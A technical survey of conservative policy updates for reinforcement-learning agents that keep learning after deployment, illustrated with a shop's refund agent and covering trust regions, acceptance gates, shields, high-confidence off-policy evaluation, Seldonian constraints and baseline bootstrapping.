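# Conservative policy updates for agents that learn online in deployment

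## How a deployed agent learns and where harm can be limited

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from the results of its own actions. It acts, receives a number that scores the outcome (the reward), and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Developers have mostly run this process in simulators and games and switched learning off before release. Some agents now continue learning while people use them. Their mistakes then affect customers and working computer systems, and anything they learn wrongly immediately changes how a live product behaves.

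A conservative policy update changes a deployed agent's policy under a limit on the damage the change can do. The methods for setting that limit come from statistics, control theory, software verification and the release practices of internet companies, and they guarantee quite different things.

### The learning loop

An online shop might use a language model as a support agent, with access to the order database and the payment system, to handle 2,000 refund requests a day. When a customer writes that a parcel arrived damaged, the agent can refund at once, ask for a photograph, or refuse. Feedback comes later, as a rating from the customer, a correction from an employee, or a report from the finance department that the claim was false. The shop uses this feedback to update the agent, and the updated agent answers the next request.

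*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this loop. The agent's state before each task consists of the model's weights, which are the numbers inside its neural network, and whatever persists outside the network, such as memories or skill files. The agent gets only one live attempt, because a customer who has had an answer moves on. It then receives one piece of feedback, and an update procedure turns the old state and the history so far into a new state.

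Tan and colleagues test whether learning improves performance by running a frozen copy of the original agent on the same tasks and averaging the difference in scores. If the learning agent scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 on three customers' requests and the frozen copy scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, the average gain is about 0.07, but the second customer got worse service than the frozen agent would have given.

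### Policies and the distance between them

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The deployed policy is the one now serving customers; a candidate policy is a changed version proposed as its replacement. For claims of damage to cheap goods, the shop's two policies might look like this:

| Action | Deployed policy | Candidate policy | Importance ratio |
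|---|---|---|---|
| Refund at once | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| Ask for a photograph | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Refuse | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The return is the total reward over one episode, here one request from first message to last. Suppose the shop awards 1 for a request settled correctly and subtracts 0.1 for each extra question and 5 for paying a false claim. A justified refund has a return of 0.9 if the agent first asks for one photograph. An agent that refunds 100 claims without asking questions, five of them false, averages (95 − 25)/100 = 0.70. Training is meant to raise this average. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) also shrinks later rewards by a discount factor, which keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. Refund requests end soon enough not to need one.

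A reference policy is a fixed earlier version against which the shop measures change, such as the one its accountants approved in January. It matters because small changes add up. Ten updates that each raise the chance of an immediate refund by 0.02 take it from 0.70 to 0.90, even though each candidate stays close to its predecessor. A limit measured from the deployed policy would allow all ten. For this reason, *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026), a paper on training language models, uses separate symbols for the policy in training, the previous policy that supplies the samples, and the reference policy.

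On-policy data come from the policy being trained, but the log comes from the deployed policy. The deployed policy refunds about 700 of 1,000 claims at once, while the candidate would refund 800, so the log has too few refunds and too many refusals to represent the candidate. The importance ratio corrects for this. It is the candidate's probability of an action divided by the probability under the policy that generated the data. Weighting each logged refund by 1.14 and each logged refusal by 0.5 restores the candidate's proportions. The ratios multiply over several actions, so a conversation with five actions that each have a ratio of 1.14 counts nearly double. Reweighting cannot recover the results of an action the deployed policy never took.

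Two measures describe the overall difference between the policies. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, here ½ × (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.10. The choices of two policies at this distance can be paired so that they agree on 90% of requests. KL divergence is the average, over the actions of one policy, of the logarithm of its probability divided by the other's. It is 0.033 from deployed to candidate and 0.029 in the other direction, so the order matters. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) uses Pinsker's inequality to connect the two measures. The inequality says that total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, about 0.13 here. A cap on KL divergence therefore also caps total variation, but not the reverse. For example, a candidate with probabilities 0.80, 0.20 and 0, which never refuses anyone, is still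 only 0.10 away in total variation, but the KL divergence from deployed to candidate is infinite.

Neither measure accounts for how much harm an action can do. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares changes in the probability of two tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model emits one at a time. The first token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, a ratio of 100, although only 0.0099 of the probability has moved. The second falls from 0.99 to 0.80, an unremarkable ratio of about 0.81, but 0.19 of the probability has moved to other tokens. The paper is concerned with training stability, for which the first change is close to negligible. But if the rare token begins a transfer of 5,000 dollars, the shop has gone from one such transfer every five days to twenty a day.

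### Weight updates and text updates

The shop can change its agent's policy in two ways. A weight update trains the network itself. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that does this by training a small set of added weights on production conversations and loading them into the running server. A text update changes only what the model reads, such as its prompt, stored memories or skill files.

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested text updates on a simulated bank's customer service, with 97 tasks and four trials of each. After a conversation, the agent wrote a when-then rule that it could look up later. When told only whether it was right or wrong, it succeeded 1.6 times as often as an agent that could search the bank's roughly 700 policy documents but had no memory. When it also saw the correct sequence of actions after a failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often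 as that agent. The researchers were testing their own product, the feedback contained no errors, and the same tasks were repeated, so the results are better evidence that an agent can retain a lesson than that the lesson helps with a new customer.

Tablan and colleagues list three drawbacks of weight updates: they need training infrastructure, they risk making the network forget old skills, and each one requires a new round of evaluation and safety checks. The third drawback also applies to text updates, because a new written rule can produce a new policy just as retraining can. For example, a rule that late parcels need no photograph can raise the probability of an immediate refund from 0.70 to nearly 1 in a single step. The advantage of text is that an employee can read the rule and delete it.

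That advantage can be temporary. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, tested on two text-based games, in which the model writes lessons from its deployment experience and then trains until it behaves the same without the written lessons as it did with them. The developer then redeploys the model and repeats the cycle. In the shop, once a bad refund rule had gone through this training, no one could remove it by deleting a line of text.

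### Two harms, and why freezing the agent does not remove them

The first harm is a single bad action taken in order to learn. The agent must sometimes skip asking for photographs to find out whether they are worth asking for. If it does so on 1% of requests and loses at most 40 dollars each time, the experiment costs no more than 800 dollars a day. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard statement of this problem, which it called safe exploration. The problem is how to keep an agent's experiments from doing harm, perhaps beyond repair, that outweighs the long-run value of what it learns. The paper's example is a cleaning robot, which should try different ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

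The second harm is an update that makes the policy worse for everyone until somebody notices. Suppose the shop trains on customer ratings. People whose false claims succeed give excellent ratings, and after the next update the agent wrongly pays an extra 5% of requests. That is 100 requests and 4,000 dollars a day, or 56,000 dollars if the finance department takes two weeks to notice. These losses come from the agent acting on what it has learned, not from experimenting. Restoring the old policy stops further losses but doesn't recover the money already paid. Reducing experimentation to limit the first harm can worsen the second, because the agent then gathers less of the evidence that would expose a bad update.

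An obvious remedy is to stop learning at release. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, argue against it for what they call measurable deployment, where an agent of limited capacity still receives a reward signal after release. If the world is too complicated for any policy within the agent's reach to be the best one, they reason, then the best agent never stops adjusting. They name four sources of change:

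- The agent's own actions alter its surroundings. Customers find out which complaint brings the fastest refund.
- The environment changes for outside reasons, as when the shop switches courier or the Christmas rush begins.
- The goals change, because management or a regulator redefines a good outcome.
- Situations turn up that training never covered, such as a new kind of fraud.

Their own experiment is a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. Policies frozen at earlier stages lack the force to raise it, while the agent that keeps learning copes. The experiment shows the harm of freezing a policy, but it has no customers whom a bad update could affect. Their commercial cases, Lyft's ride matching and Cursor's code completion, are more informative about that risk.

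Behdin and colleagues answer the objection that a fixed, thoroughly tested policy is safer by arguing that such a policy either degrades or needs human intervention, and that both carry risks. This refutes the idea that a frozen agent stays as safe as it was when tested, but it doesn't establish that a learning agent is safer. They accept that periodic retraining is a form of continual learning, but they dislike that people outside the agent decide when and how it happens. Those outside decisions are often the safeguard against harm. They advise constant monitoring and a fallback policy, and they limit their claim to cases where the reward exists and can be trusted, which excludes, for example, a shop's agent that learns from ratings given by successful fraudsters.

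### Four points at which to limit harm

The earliest chance to limit harm comes while the update is being computed. A common method subtracts from the expected return a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the candidate in the table earns 0.05 more than the deployed policy, which is also the reference here. With a penalty weight of 1, the gain shrinks to 0.021 and the change still looks worthwhile. With a weight of 2, the result is negative and training moves the policy less. Another option is a hard cap on how far the policy can move from the reference. Schulman and colleagues proved a lower bound on the new policy's expected return that holds if the two policies stay close in every situation. These controls act on a training step, so they do not directly restrict an employee or an agent adding a sentence to a memory file.

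An acceptance gate can determine whether a candidate policy replaces the deployed one. It might require 95% confidence that the candidate's average return is no more than 0.02 below the deployed policy's. Statistical methods can make this guarantee precise, whether the update changes text or weights. But the guarantee covers only the average, so a candidate can pass even if it makes some customers much worse off. If returns rise from 0.80 to 0.84 for 95% of customers and fall from 0.80 to 0.44 for the other 5%, the average still rises to 0.82.

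A shield works later, at the moment of action. It sits outside the policy and blocks or replaces any action that breaks a stated rule, such as a rule that no refund above 200 dollars goes out without an employee's approval. Amodei and colleagues describe an early form, a robot helicopter with a hard-coded routine that takes over and gains height whenever it comes too near the ground, and add that this works when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, distinguish soft constraints, which hold on average, from hard ones, which the agent must never break. A shield can enforce a hard constraint whatever the policy has learned, provided it checks every action and classifies it correctly. It enforces only the rule as written, so five refunds of 199 dollars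 to the same customer would pass. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, warns that fixed safety specifications can become obsolete as conditions change, and that shields that only react may intervene too late.

The last way to limit harm is to restrict how many customers the new policy serves. In a canary deployment, the shop sends a small share of requests to the candidate and withdraws it if results worsen. This limits how many customers a bad candidate can affect, but doesn't guarantee that the candidate is good. With 1% of traffic, the bad update described above would wrongly pay one extra claim a day instead of a hundred. It would also be harder to spot, and the shop might need weeks to detect it, because one extra loss among twenty requests looks much like chance. Testing a candidate on the log of past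 requests covers far more cases and exposes no customers.

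## High-confidence policy improvement: testing a new policy on logged data

The shop's log shows how the deployed policy handled 2,000 requests a day, and the shop wants to use it to estimate how well the candidate would have done. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turns this estimate into an acceptance test. The user sets a floor for the average return, normally the deployed policy's own average, and an error probability δ, such as 5%. The algorithm then either proposes a new policy or reports "no solution found". The probability that it proposes a policy whose true average return is below the floor is at most δ.

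### Searching on one part of the log, testing on the other

The algorithm uses a fifth of the logged episodes to compare many policies and pick one as the candidate. It then uses the other four fifths to estimate the candidate's return and compute a lower confidence bound, a number that the true average return exceeds with probability 1 − δ. If the bound reaches the floor, the candidate passes. Otherwise, the shop keeps the deployed policy and collects more data.

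Using the same episodes to choose a policy and to test it would invalidate the guarantee, because a search through many policies finds some that look good by luck. If the shop tests two bad policies and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can reach 10%, and a search may cover thousands. Testing only the chosen policy, once, on fresh episodes keeps the risk at 5%.

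Thomas and colleagues also steer the search towards candidate policies that are likely to pass the test. When they have little data, they consider only mixtures of the initial policy and a new one. In an equal mixture, an action that had a probability of 0.4 under the initial policy must have a probability between 0.2 and 0.7.

### The estimate and its margin of error

To estimate the candidate's return, the algorithm multiplies the return of each logged episode by the importance ratios of all the actions in it:

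weighted return = R × r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T

Here R is the episode's return, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and r_t is the importance ratio at step t. To compute the ratios, the shop has to record each action and the deployed policy's probability of choosing it.

Suppose each request needs only one action, and that immediate refunds have an average return of 0.8, requests for a photograph 0.7 and refusals 0.4. The deployed policy then averages 0.70 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.7 + 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.74. Multiplying the three returns by the ratios 1.14, 0.75 and 0.5 gives the candidate's average, 0.765. If the candidate also used an action that the deployed policy never takes, the estimate would miss that action's returns and err on the safe side by being too low.

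The simplest lower bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true average ≥ estimated average − b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of test episodes and b is the largest value that a weighted return can take. With b = 1, 1,000 episodes and δ = 5%, the margin is 0.039, so the candidate's estimated gain over the floor must exceed 0.039. The refund candidate gains only 0.025. Its largest ratio is 1.14, and it would need about 3,100 test episodes for an even chance of passing. That is two days of the shop's log, including the fifth that goes to the search.

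The margin is proportional to b but shrinks only with the square root of n. If the importance weights widen the range to 100, the same precision takes 100² times as many episodes, or 10 million, which the shop would need nearly fourteen years to collect.

### Why long tasks defeat the test

The range grows with the length of the task because the ratios multiply. A ratio of 1.1 at every step multiplies to about 2.6 over 10 steps and about 13,800 over 100 steps. By Hoeffding's inequality, the 100-step task could need 190 million times as many episodes as a task with a range of 1.

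In a companion paper, *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) measured the effect on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley. They used 100,000 episodes of at most 20 steps. The largest possible weighted return was more than a billion, but the largest in the data was about 316 and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 on the expected weighted return, which cannot be negative.

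Their remedy was to cap the weighted returns. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true average. The algorithm chooses the cap on a twentieth of the data and computes the bound on the rest. In Mountain Car the best cap was around 100, and the bound rose to 0.154.

Capping works when extreme weights are possible but rare. In very long tasks, ordinary weights vary too much as well. If each ratio is equally likely to be 1.1 or 0.9, the average squared weight is 1.01 raised to the number of steps, which is 2.7 after 100 steps and about 21,000 after 1,000. By a common rule of thumb, which divides the number of episodes by this figure, a million logged episodes of 1,000 steps are about as informative as 48 episodes run with the candidate policy. For a language model, each token is an action, so an agent can take 1,000 steps in a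 few messages.

*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes that the high variance can make the data requirement prohibitive. In *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas and Brunskill developed an estimator whose mean squared error is often orders of magnitude smaller than that of earlier ones. But the gate requires a confidence bound, which a smaller average error does not provide.

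### What the experiments found

Thomas and colleagues tested their gate on a four-by-four grid, Mountain Car, and an advertising task built from a Fortune 20 company's data. They set δ to 5% and used an estimate of the initial policy's return as the floor. They compared the capped bound, which needs no further statistical assumptions, with two approximate bounds that need less data, one from Student's t-test and one from resampling the episodes.

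In Mountain Car, no policy change passed the test under the capped bound with 50 episodes of data. Changes did pass with 900 episodes, or with 400 when the search used mixtures with the initial policy. With resampling, a change could pass after as few as 50 episodes. Fewer than 0.6% of the Mountain Car decisions were wrong approvals, and there were no errors in the other two tasks.

The advertising result is weaker evidence than it sounds because it comes from only ten simulated runs of about 3,000 episodes. If each run had a 5% chance of an error, all ten would still be error-free 60% of the time. The researchers also ran a repeated version of the algorithm that reuses old test episodes in later safety tests. Its exact guarantee holds only until the policy first changes, because by then those episodes have influenced which policy gathers the new data. Even with fresh test data each time,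 the risk of adopting at least one bad policy can grow to k × δ over k updates, a correction Thomas (2017) made to the original paper in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*.

The companion paper has a more demanding advertising test. Its simulator, built from a Fortune 50 company's website data, describes each visitor by 31 numbers, and the policy chooses between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor. The new policy raised the click rate from 0.38% to 0.43%, but the gate needed 2 million episodes to certify any improvement. It could then guarantee an average of at least 0.077 clicks per visitor, compared with 0.0765 for the old policy and a true value of 0.086 for the new one. A site with several hundred thousand visitors a day can collect that much data in about a week, while the refund shop would need almost three years.

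### Choosing which harm to bound

A floor under the average return is of little use if the return leaves out the harm that matters. A refund policy could save money by refusing more honest customers and pass the test easily. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), let the user define the harm separately. They call the framework Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. It requires that

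Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data, a(D) is the policy or model that the algorithm produces from them, and g is the user's measure of harm, scaled so that anything above zero is unacceptable. For the shop, g could be the candidate's rate of wrongful refusals minus the deployed policy's. The user can add further constraints, each with its own δ. The 2015 gate is the special case in which the only harm is a fall in the return.

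The probability in this formula is over possible data sets. With δ = 5%, the algorithm would return an unacceptable policy for at most one data set in twenty. This doesn't mean that 95% of customers escape harm, because g is usually an average.

In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from nine entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% probability.

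In another experiment, closer to a deployed agent, a policy chose insulin doses before meals for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The constraint was that low blood sugar must not become more prevalent. The standard algorithm's reward included a penalty for low blood sugar, but the algorithm often proposed policies that made it more prevalent. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. The researchers present this as a proof of principle, not a treatment. They also exclude harms that the user never thought of, which may be most of the harms from a language model with access to a payment system.

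### The same gate for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied the Seldonian framework to chatbots. In ordinary training from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Here one model learns from judgements of helpfulness, and a separate cost model from judgements of which answer is more harmful.

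The algorithm splits the prompts into a training part and a test part. During training it maximizes the helpfulness score while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the average cost below a threshold. This estimate adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average, so that the trained model has some room to spare in the test. The trained model then answers the test prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the algorithm computes an upper bound on the average cost:

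upper bound = average + t × s / √m

Here, s is the standard deviation of the scores, m is the number of test prompts and t comes from Student's t distribution. With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and δ = 10%, the average must be at least about 0.10 below the threshold. If the model fails the test, the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the developer can go back to the base model.

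The candidate writes its own answers, so this test needs no importance ratios and long answers don't inflate the margin. But the test only works when an episode consists of one prompt and one answer. In the shop, customers reply to what the agent writes, and the log contains no replies to messages that the deployed policy never sent. To test a tool-using agent this way, the shop would need simulated customers and a copy of its payment system, and the guarantee would then apply only to the simulation.

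Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. To check the guarantee, they repeated the procedure 30 times on the smallest, with 1,000 training prompts and δ = 10%. None of the 30 resulting models was unsafe by the cost model's standard. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs would produce no failures only about 4% of the time. But all 30 candidates passed the gate, so the experiment shows that the pessimistic training works but provides little evidence about whether the gate rejects unsafe models.

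They also trained the Llama model once at each of five increasingly strict thresholds. Their method met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the held-out test, missed the two strictest. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged their method's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

### Whose judgement the bound rests on

The guarantee applies to the average score from the cost model, which predicts how the people who labelled the training pairs would judge answers they never saw. If the labellers overlooked a type of harm, or the cost model scores it wrongly, testing on more prompts makes the estimate of that average more precise but doesn't correct the error.

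The threshold has no fixed meaning, because the cost model learns only from differences between two answers. Adding 3 to every cost would fit the labels equally well but could make a passing model fail. Safe RLHF has extra training terms that push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out. Somebody therefore has to read answers with costs near the threshold and decide whether they are acceptable.

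The test also assumes that prompts after release resemble the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can degrade when language changes or users rephrase harmful requests to evade detection. Suppose a model's average cost is −1 on ordinary prompts and +4 on manipulative ones. If 10% of prompts are manipulative, the average is −0.5, which meets a limit of zero. If their share rises to 30%, the average becomes +0.5 and the same model would fail. The refund shop should expect such a shift, because customers who find a phrase that gets money out of the new policy will use it again.

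The 2015 test depends on the same assumption. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* notes that companies often retrain advertising policies every day because conditions change. The shop can also repeat the test on recent requests, but those requests will always come from customers who had not yet adapted to the candidate policy.

### Bounding the share of bad cases

An average can also hide a small group of very bad results. *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) instead certifies the lower end of the scores. The method uses 4,000 prompts to propose a minimum score for each candidate, then checks on 2,500 fresh prompts whether more than 10% of the candidate's answers fall below it. Because the check counts failures, one extreme score cannot distort it. A candidate can be new weights or just a new system prompt, so the test also suits text updates.

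With 24 candidates and 11 benchmarks, the certified minimum was correct in 96.4% of 500 trials, against a target of 95%. The method chose no candidate in 2.4% of trials. A jury of five language models produced the scores. Shihab and colleagues state that the guarantee covers this jury's scores, but not human safety or a change of judge or prompts after release.

In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) make a limit on the share of bad cases part of training. They take a set of prompts with known safe answers and measure how much less likely each answer has become since training began. At most 5% of the answers may drop in probability by more than about a tenth. A limit on the average drop would not ensure this.

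A count of bad cases isn't smooth enough to train on, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a smooth upper bound on the true share of bad cases. With their settings, limiting this bound amounts to strictly limiting the average loss, without letting improvements on some prompts cancel losses on others. Whenever a training step would break the limit, the algorithm makes the smallest correction needed to stay within it.

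In a test of the method, half the training data consisted of harmful examples. With Qwen 3.5 4B and school mathematics problems, ordinary training raised the share of harmful answers on 700 separate prompts from 35% to 64%, while the constrained version kept it at 36%. However, the constrained version reached only 27% accuracy in mathematics, compared with 63% for ordinary training. On a simpler task, classifying the sentiment of sentences, the constraint reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

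The limit is relative to the starting model, so it preserves that model's faults. The Llama 3.1 8B model gave harmful answers to 79% of the prompts before this training and to about as many afterwards. The limit also applies to a fixed set of examples and gives no confidence bound for new ones. The shop could add such a bound by separately testing the model on 1,000 fresh prompts. If at most 38 show an unacceptable loss, it can be 95% confident that the true share of such prompts is below 5%.

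### Abstaining case by case

A result of "No solution found" means rejecting the whole candidate, even if it is clearly better for some customers and doubtful only for others. Other gates are also all-or-nothing. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) describes one for language models that draft several answers and keep the one with the highest score. The rule adopts a larger number of drafts only if a lower bound on the improvement is positive, and otherwise stays with one. The bound's guarantee is asymptotic, so it becomes exact only as the data grow without limit.

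In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) let a new policy abstain on individual cases, which leaves those cases to the old policy. Their algorithm finds the policy that does best on half of the training data and collects all the others that do nearly as well. Where these policies disagree, the data don't show which action is better, so the new policy may abstain. In the shop, the near-best policies might all refund cheap goods immediately but disagree about electronics. The new policy would then change only the handling of cheap goods.

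This combined policy still has to pass a test on held-out data. It is more likely to pass than a completely new policy, because customers that both policies treat the same way add no noise to the estimated difference. The algorithm tries several settings for how readily the policy abstains and divides the permitted error among the tests.

Sawarni and colleagues compared their method with two versions of the 2015 gate on synthetic data, repeating each setting 100 times. With 1,000 or more cases, their method found improvements most often, gained the most, and kept wrong adoptions at or below 5%. With 500 or fewer, skipping abstention and testing the policy with the highest estimated return worked better. The method handles a single choice between two actions, so it would suit deciding whether to grant a refund but not handling a whole conversation. Baseline bootstrapping and conformal policy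 control also fall back on the old policy, and baseline bootstrapping does so in tasks with many steps.

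## Baseline bootstrapping: keeping the old behaviour where data are scarce

Baseline bootstrapping limits a candidate policy during training, whereas a confidence test on logged data can only accept or reject a finished one. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) lets the new policy differ from the old one only where the log has enough examples to support a change. Everywhere else, the new policy copies the old policy's probabilities. The "baseline" is the old policy, and "bootstrapping" here means falling back on it, not the statistical method of resampling data.

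### The counting rule

The method needs a finite list of situations and actions. It counts how often each situation-action pair occurs in the log, and the user sets a threshold N. An action with a count below N keeps its old probability in that situation. The rest of the probability goes to the action with the highest estimated return among those with a count of at least N. To estimate returns, the method builds a model of the task from the log, using the average reward for each pair and how often each next situation followed it.

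Suppose the shop has logged 1,000 claims for cheap goods and distinguishes two situations, a new claim and a claim with a photograph. The threshold is 20.

| Situation and action | Count | Average return from here | Old policy | Training without threshold | Training with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New claim: refund at once | 700 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 | 1 |
| New claim: ask for a photograph | 200 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
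| New claim: refuse | 100 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Photograph received: refund | 160 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Photograph received: send a replacement | 36 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Photograph received: refuse | 4 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |

The old policy refused only four claims after seeing a photograph, and all four happened to be false. Without the threshold, refusal therefore looks like the best response to a photograph. The estimated value of asking for one is then 0.90, after the 0.1 penalty for the question, which is higher than the 0.80 for an immediate refund. The trained policy asks every customer for a photograph and then refuses every claim. If one claim in twenty is false, its true average is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, compared with 0.74 for the old policy.

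With the threshold, the probability of refusal after a photograph stays at 0.02. Asking for a photograph is then worth only 0.72, so every new claim gets an immediate refund and the estimated average rises to 0.80. The rule does not limit how much the probability of an action with ample data can change, and the probability of an immediate refund jumps from 0.70 to 1. The new policy also stops asking for photographs, so its log cannot be used to detect when fraud has made them worthwhile.

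Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that can lower the probability of rare actions but never raise it. If the threshold were 50, the 36 replacements would count as rare. The main version would keep sending them, while the variant would stop because they look worse than refunds. The variant did better in most of the experiments, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

### A guarantee too loose to use

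With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true return falls below the old policy's by no more than

4V / (1 − γ) × √( (2/N) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ) ) − estimated gain

V is the largest possible return, S the number of situations and A the number of actions. The discount factor γ determines how far ahead rewards matter, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 20 steps at γ = 0.95. The estimated gain is the improvement that the model built from the log predicts. The guarantee assumes that the old policy collected the log and that each situation includes everything relevant to what happens next.

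Raising the threshold reduces the first term, but it also leaves more of the policy unchanged and reduces the gain. For a fixed V, the first term grows in proportion to the number of steps that matter. Laroche and colleagues contrast this with tests based on importance ratios, which need exponentially more data as tasks get longer.

The guarantee is too loose to be useful in the main experiment, which has 25 situations, four actions, γ = 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. With N = 20 and δ = 5%, the first term of the bound is 128. Return can't drop by more than 1, so even the worst possible policy would satisfy the guarantee. Reducing the term to 0.1 would require N to be about 33 million observations per situation-action pair. In practice, N is a setting to tune, and the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

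### What the experiments found

In that experiment, an agent crosses a five-by-five grid to reach a goal, and a quarter of its moves go in the wrong direction. The old policy's return is 0.4 and the best possible is 0.6. For each log size, from 10 to 10,000 trips across the grid, Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random logs and trained a policy on each log. They reported the average return over all runs and over the worst 1% of runs.

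Ordinary training beat the old policy on average but sometimes produced terrible policies, even from large logs. The old policy takes some actions so rarely that a large log may contain only one or two examples of them, and ordinary training favours those that happened to turn out well. With a threshold of 20, baseline bootstrapping stayed safe in the worst 1% of runs and came close to the best possible return on large logs. The confidence test on logged data was also nearly safe, but the researchers had to run it at 10% confidence to get their best compromise between safety and improvement.

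Another method subtracts a penalty for rarely tried actions. With a penalty weight of 0.003, it did as well on average as baseline bootstrapping, but had some very bad runs on small logs. At 0.002 it behaved like ordinary training, and at 0.004 the agent avoided the goal. Baseline bootstrapping was much less sensitive to its threshold.

Baseline bootstrapping helps more when the old policy is already good, as it is for a company with a well-tuned product. On randomly generated tasks where the old policy was 90% of the way from random behaviour to the optimum, only baseline bootstrapping avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs. Where the old policy was only 10% of the way there, ordinary training was safe too, and baseline bootstrapping was too cautious on small logs.

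The researchers also trained a neural network to fly a simulated helicopter. Its positions and speeds vary continuously, so exact situations never recur. They therefore replaced counts with pseudo-counts, which give a logged example of the same action more weight the closer its situation is to the current one. Over 300 runs, ordinary training scored worse on average than the old policy, and its worst tenth of runs got the lowest possible score. With a threshold of at least 8, baseline bootstrapping improved both the average and the worst tenth. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks or pseudo-counts.

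### A softer threshold and an unknown old policy

Under a hard threshold of 20 examples, an action with 19 is treated the same as one with none, and an action with 20 the same as one with 20,000. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) instead gives each situation a budget for change. Changing an action's probability uses budget equal to the size of the change times the uncertainty about that action, taken here as one over the square root of its number of examples. After a photograph, moving 0.10 of probability from replacements (36 examples) to refunds (160) would use 0.025 of budget, while moving 0.10 from refunds to refusals (4 examples) would use 0.058.

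The soft version did better than the hard one on both the random tasks and the helicopter, on average and in the worst runs. Its general guarantee is weaker, though, because it needs an extra assumption about how uncertainty spreads from one situation to the next, and its error term grows with the cube of the number of steps that matter.

Both versions need the old policy's probabilities, which the shop wouldn't have if employees had handled the claims. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) estimate them from frequencies, so 700 immediate refunds in 1,000 new claims become a probability of 0.70. This adds an error term to the guarantee, and that term halves when the number of logged episodes quadruples. In their experiments, using the estimate reduced performance only slightly.

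### Why counting fails for language models

For a language model, the situation is the whole conversation so far, and customers almost never write exactly the same thing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible messages of 20 tokens. Nearly every situation in the log therefore occurs only once, with one action. Any threshold of two or more freezes the policy in those situations. A threshold of one changes nothing either, because the method can reassign only the observed action's probability, and only to that same action.

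The shop could group conversations under labels such as "new claim, cheap goods". That would make the counts large enough to use, but the guarantee would then hold only if all conversations in a group behave alike, and this group would include both honest customers and practised fraudsters. Pseudo-counts have a similar problem. "The parcel arrived damaged" and "the parcel arrived undamaged" differ by two letters, and a similarity measure that rates them as close would treat evidence about one as evidence about the other.

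### Capping the importance ratio

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits departures from the old policy without counting how often each situation appears in the data. The method starts with an old policy whose average harm is acceptable, a log of that policy's actions and the harm each one caused, and a candidate policy trained by any method. The user sets the highest acceptable average harm, α, and the method finds how much of the candidate's behaviour the user can adopt within that limit.

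One method blends the old policy and the candidate using a cap, β. It gives each action either its probability under the candidate or β times its probability under the old policy, whichever is smaller, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A very low β reproduces the old policy, and a very high β reproduces the candidate.

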